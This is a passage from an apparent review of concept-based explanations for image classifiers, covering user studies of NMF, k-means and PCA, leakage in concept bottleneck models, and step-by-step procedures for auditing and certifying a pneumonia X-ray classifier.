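To measure interpretability, they recruited 157 people online and divided them into nine groups, one for each combination of three classifiers and three methods. Each participant saw a picture with one concept highlighted and had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five examples. Participants practiced on five pictures and were then tested on 15. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

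| Classifier | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The differences between methods were significant for every classifier (p < 0.001). In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, NMF beat PCA on every classifier (p < 0.001). Its lead over k-means was significant only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019), not on the two ResNets (p = 0.159 and 1.00). K-means beat PCA on both ResNets (p < 0.001) but not on Inception-V3 (p = 0.754).

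Choosing PCA over NMF therefore gains slightly more faithfulness but loses clarity, since people matched PCA's concepts correctly 23 to 37 percentage points less often. NMF is more faithful than k-means, and its concepts are at least as easy to recognise, but k-means gave more stable concepts in Fel and colleagues' comparison.

Each group had only about 17 people. Zhang and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which probably raised PCA's score the most, because its users scored closest to chance. The task tests whether people recognise a concept, not whether they can predict the classifier's answers.

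Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. On the ImageNet ResNet, people using PCA were right about half as often as people using NMF, but they were about equally confident (78.3% on average, compared with 77.7%). An analyst who chose a method based on participants' confidence would have had no reason to avoid PCA.

### Showing what the explanation leaves out

One way to keep a short explanation honest is to show the residual next to the concepts. At the last layer, its contribution to each logit is exact. The most useful figure is its effect on the gap between the two highest classes, c and d:

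(w_c − w_d) · r

Suppose the concepts contribute 6.0 to "wolf" and 6.2 to "husky", the residual adds 1.0 and 0.3, and the constants are zero. The classifier's output is "wolf", by 7.0 to 6.5, but the concepts alone would give "husky". A reader who saw only the concepts would get a plausible explanation that doesn't account for the decision. The share of pictures where the two results differ is easy to calculate and would be worth reporting with every global explanation.

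Reporting the residual gives the reader one more line to read. It doesn't make the explanation more complete, because a large residual shows that something is missing but not what.

### Offering several levels of detail

An analyst can also publish a five-concept summary along with a more detailed 25-concept version. This works best if the longer version includes the original five concepts. PCA ensures this because it keeps its first five directions when it adds a sixth. NMF finds a new set of concepts each time the number changes, so a reader who moves from five concepts to 25 may not find the original five among them. CRAFT avoids this problem by splitting a concept into narrower ones.

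More detail doesn't always make an explanation more faithful. Extra concepts barely helped several methods under SURF, and the coverage of Vasu and colleagues' rules levelled off after the first few clauses. An analyst should therefore measure faithfulness at each level of detail and drop any level that makes the explanation longer without making it more faithful.

Rudin points out that even a large logical model can give a short explanation for each case. For example, a list of 200 rules is too long to memorise, but only one rule decides each picture. This helps someone checking individual decisions more than someone who wants to understand a whole class.

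### Using the simplified model itself

When explanations have to be accurate, Zhang and colleagues suggest the more drastic step of replacing the network's last layers with the approximate model and using that to classify images. With 30 or more concepts from NMF or PCA, this lowered accuracy by 2–5%, and the explanation was then 100% faithful to the model in use.

The original ResNet-50 was wrong on 23.85% of ImageNet pictures, so if the loss in accuracy is in percentage points, the simplified model would make about 8% to 21% more mistakes. The simplified model also isn't a complete replacement, because Zhang and colleagues considered only the top five classes for each picture, presumably those the original network ranked highest.

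The perfect score covers only the step from concepts to answer, because the encoder is as opaque as before.

### Building a readable model

Rudin argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones, and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The strongest evidence comes from tabular data whose features are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved performance much more.

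For photographs, Rudin's main example is the part-prototype network, which was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. But in the HIVE studies, people believed more than half of such a network's wrong answers, even though they had access to its real computation.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate, readable models. A limited amount of data usually allows many models that are almost equally accurate, which together are called the Rashomon set. The larger this set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for a given task or that anyone can find it.

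*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) makes the disagreement testable. A trade-off with accuracy exists only if none of the accurate models is interpretable, which depends on how much accuracy is required. Suppose the best classifier is right 95% of the time and the best interpretable one 93%. There is a trade-off for someone who needs at least 94% accuracy, but not for someone who needs 92%.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

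Concept bottleneck models are the most direct attempt to build a readable image classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced them and tested them on 11,788 photographs of birds and on 36,369 records of knee X-rays. Its joint version trains the network to minimise

error on the label + λ × error on the concepts

The model performed competitively on both tasks and predicted the concepts accurately. The value of λ was 1 for the X-rays but only 0.01 for the birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that results depend heavily on λ, because a higher value enforces the concepts more strictly.

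The weakness of these models is leakage, which means that a concept's score contains information that the concept doesn't. Suppose a model has to distinguish equal numbers of crows and ravens, and its only concept is "black wings". Every bird has black wings, so the concept provides no information about the species. But if the network gives every crow a score of 0.91 and every raven 0.97, the last layer can tell them apart perfectly. The concept predictions are all correct, but "black wings" doesn't explain how the model distinguishes the two species.

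Researchers describe this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the label if

I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

In the example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

#### Testing for leakage

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) emphasises that high concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Its test starts with the concepts least related to the label and trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on their predicted scores. If the predicted scores give better label predictions, they must contain information about the label that the true values don't.

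*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two simpler tests. The first shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance. The second replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should never make the model worse if it uses what the concepts mean. A widely used model that needs no concept labels leaks strongly by these tests, because its last layer predicts the class from the exact concept scores.

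A low leakage score does not show that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

#### Whether to remove it

The simplest remedy is to pass only yes-or-no concepts to the last layer, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a hard bottleneck. The crow and the raven would then both get a 1, and the model couldn't distinguish them. This makes the explanation more faithful, but it makes the model less accurate if the list of concepts is incomplete.

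*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete concept lists are normal and that some leakage is therefore desirable. The main experiment used only 22 of the bird concepts. A model restricted to them was right 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 additional activations that had no assigned meaning was right 73.3% of the time. Both predicted the 22 concepts about equally well.

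The larger model was trained with a penalty for wrong answers when given the true concepts, so that it would respond properly to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the larger and restricted models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as between two runs of the restricted model (4.5). Without the penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

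These results show that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly and respond to corrections, but not that those concepts explain its answers. The additional 26 percentage points of accuracy most likely come from the 500 unnamed activations. Many small weights can matter together even if none of them is among the top five.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems wrong for the step from concepts to answer. The concepts in a hard bottleneck fully determine the model's answer, even a bad one, although they can't explain the correct label.

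One compromise is to keep the additional activations separate from the concepts and limit their number. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) trained models with between 0 and 64 of them. It then changed the concepts and the additional activations separately to see whether information had leaked between them. An engineer could use the same approach to find the smallest number that gives acceptable accuracy.

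### A trade-off with three sides

Replacing a model with a simpler one improves faithfulness but reduces accuracy, so the choice also depends on how much accuracy matters. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between faithfulness, understandability and performance. According to the paper, post-hoc methods give up faithfulness, automatically chosen features are hard to understand, and decision trees lose accuracy.

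They try to get all three with a network that chooses a few groups of features, which people defined in advance, and then ignores everything else, so the list of groups it used is exact. On measurements from breast-tissue samples, the best version was 94.9% accurate, compared with 89.7% for an ordinary network. On news articles, the two were almost equal, at 90.4% and 89.9%.

However, Swamy and colleagues didn't test it on image datasets, so the results don't settle the question for image classifiers. The explanation is also less complete than it seems. A user learns which groups mattered but not how, because each group goes to its own small network, which can be as opaque as any other.

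### An auditor looking for a spurious cue

Suppose an auditor has to find out whether a hospital's pneumonia classifier relies on anything besides the patient's lungs. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that did so, responding to the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the type of machine. The auditor can accept an explanation with low faithfulness, because one more experiment can rule out a false lead, while a missed cue could harm patients.

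Selvaraju and colleagues found a fault this way in a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. Their heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The heatmaps only had to suggest where to look, because the researchers could then check the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

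The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Collect enough pictures that the classifier labels as pneumonia, including its mistakes. If a cue appears in 2% of them, 149 pictures give a 95% chance of including it at least once. Extracting it as a concept takes more, and 1,000 pictures would contain about 20 examples.
2. Extract concepts from crops with NMF, because a list of labelled body parts would have no entry for printed text. Show a few concepts at a time, with example pictures and not just names, but don't limit the total. Start with rare concepts that occur in misclassified pictures.
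3. Test every suspicious concept on the classifier. Suppose that painting out the printed word changes the answer in 46 of 200 pictures, and painting out an equally large empty patch changes it in 3. The effects are 23% and 1.5%, so the word matters.
4. Plant a different cue in a copy of the classifier and ask colleagues to find it without telling them what it is. The share who succeed is a rough measure of how much the search would miss.
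5. Report the size of each effect, the result for the empty patch, the number of pictures and the share of colleagues who found the planted cue. If the search finds nothing, the report should state how common a cue would have to be for the search to find it, and not that the classifier has no spurious cues.

In Adebayo and colleagues' study, few people rejected faulty classifiers unless someone had warned them. Rudin's belief that any explanation would have revealed the problem with the word "portable" is therefore too optimistic. The fourth step is meant to measure this tendency to miss faults without a warning.

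### An engineer certifying behaviour

A clear but approximate explanation isn't enough for an engineer who has to certify the same kind of classifier for use without a radiologist checking each answer. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. In a hospital system that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, the explanation would be wrong about 10,000 decisions, and nobody would know which ones.

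1. Set the lowest acceptable accuracy, then train readable models and test them on the same pictures as the opaque one. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing opaque models should have to report this comparison. If the figures are 95% and 93%, the readable model would make 2,000 more mistakes a year, and the hospital has to decide whether being able to check its reasoning is worth that.
2. If a readable model is accurate enough, choose it. Use a hard bottleneck if possible, and test for leakage and for any route from the image to the answer that avoids the concepts. Measure the accuracy of each concept separately, because the encoder is still opaque.
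3. Otherwise, certify specific claims by testing the classifier itself. One claim might be that removing printed text doesn't change the answer. If there are no failures in n randomly chosen pictures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 pictures without a single failure.
4. Use the explanation to decide which cases need a person. If the concepts alone would give a different answer from the classifier, send the picture to a radiologist. Measure how many pictures this affects and whether the classifier really makes fewer mistakes on the rest.
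5. Report both models' accuracy, every claim tested with its number of pictures and failures, and the share of decisions that the concepts don't explain. Give the results for the worst group of patients as well as the average.

The certificate should also name the hospitals and X-ray machines that supplied the test pictures. The 3/n limit applies only to pictures from the same sources. Rudin warns that new equipment alone can substantially reduce accuracy, so a new machine would require new tests.
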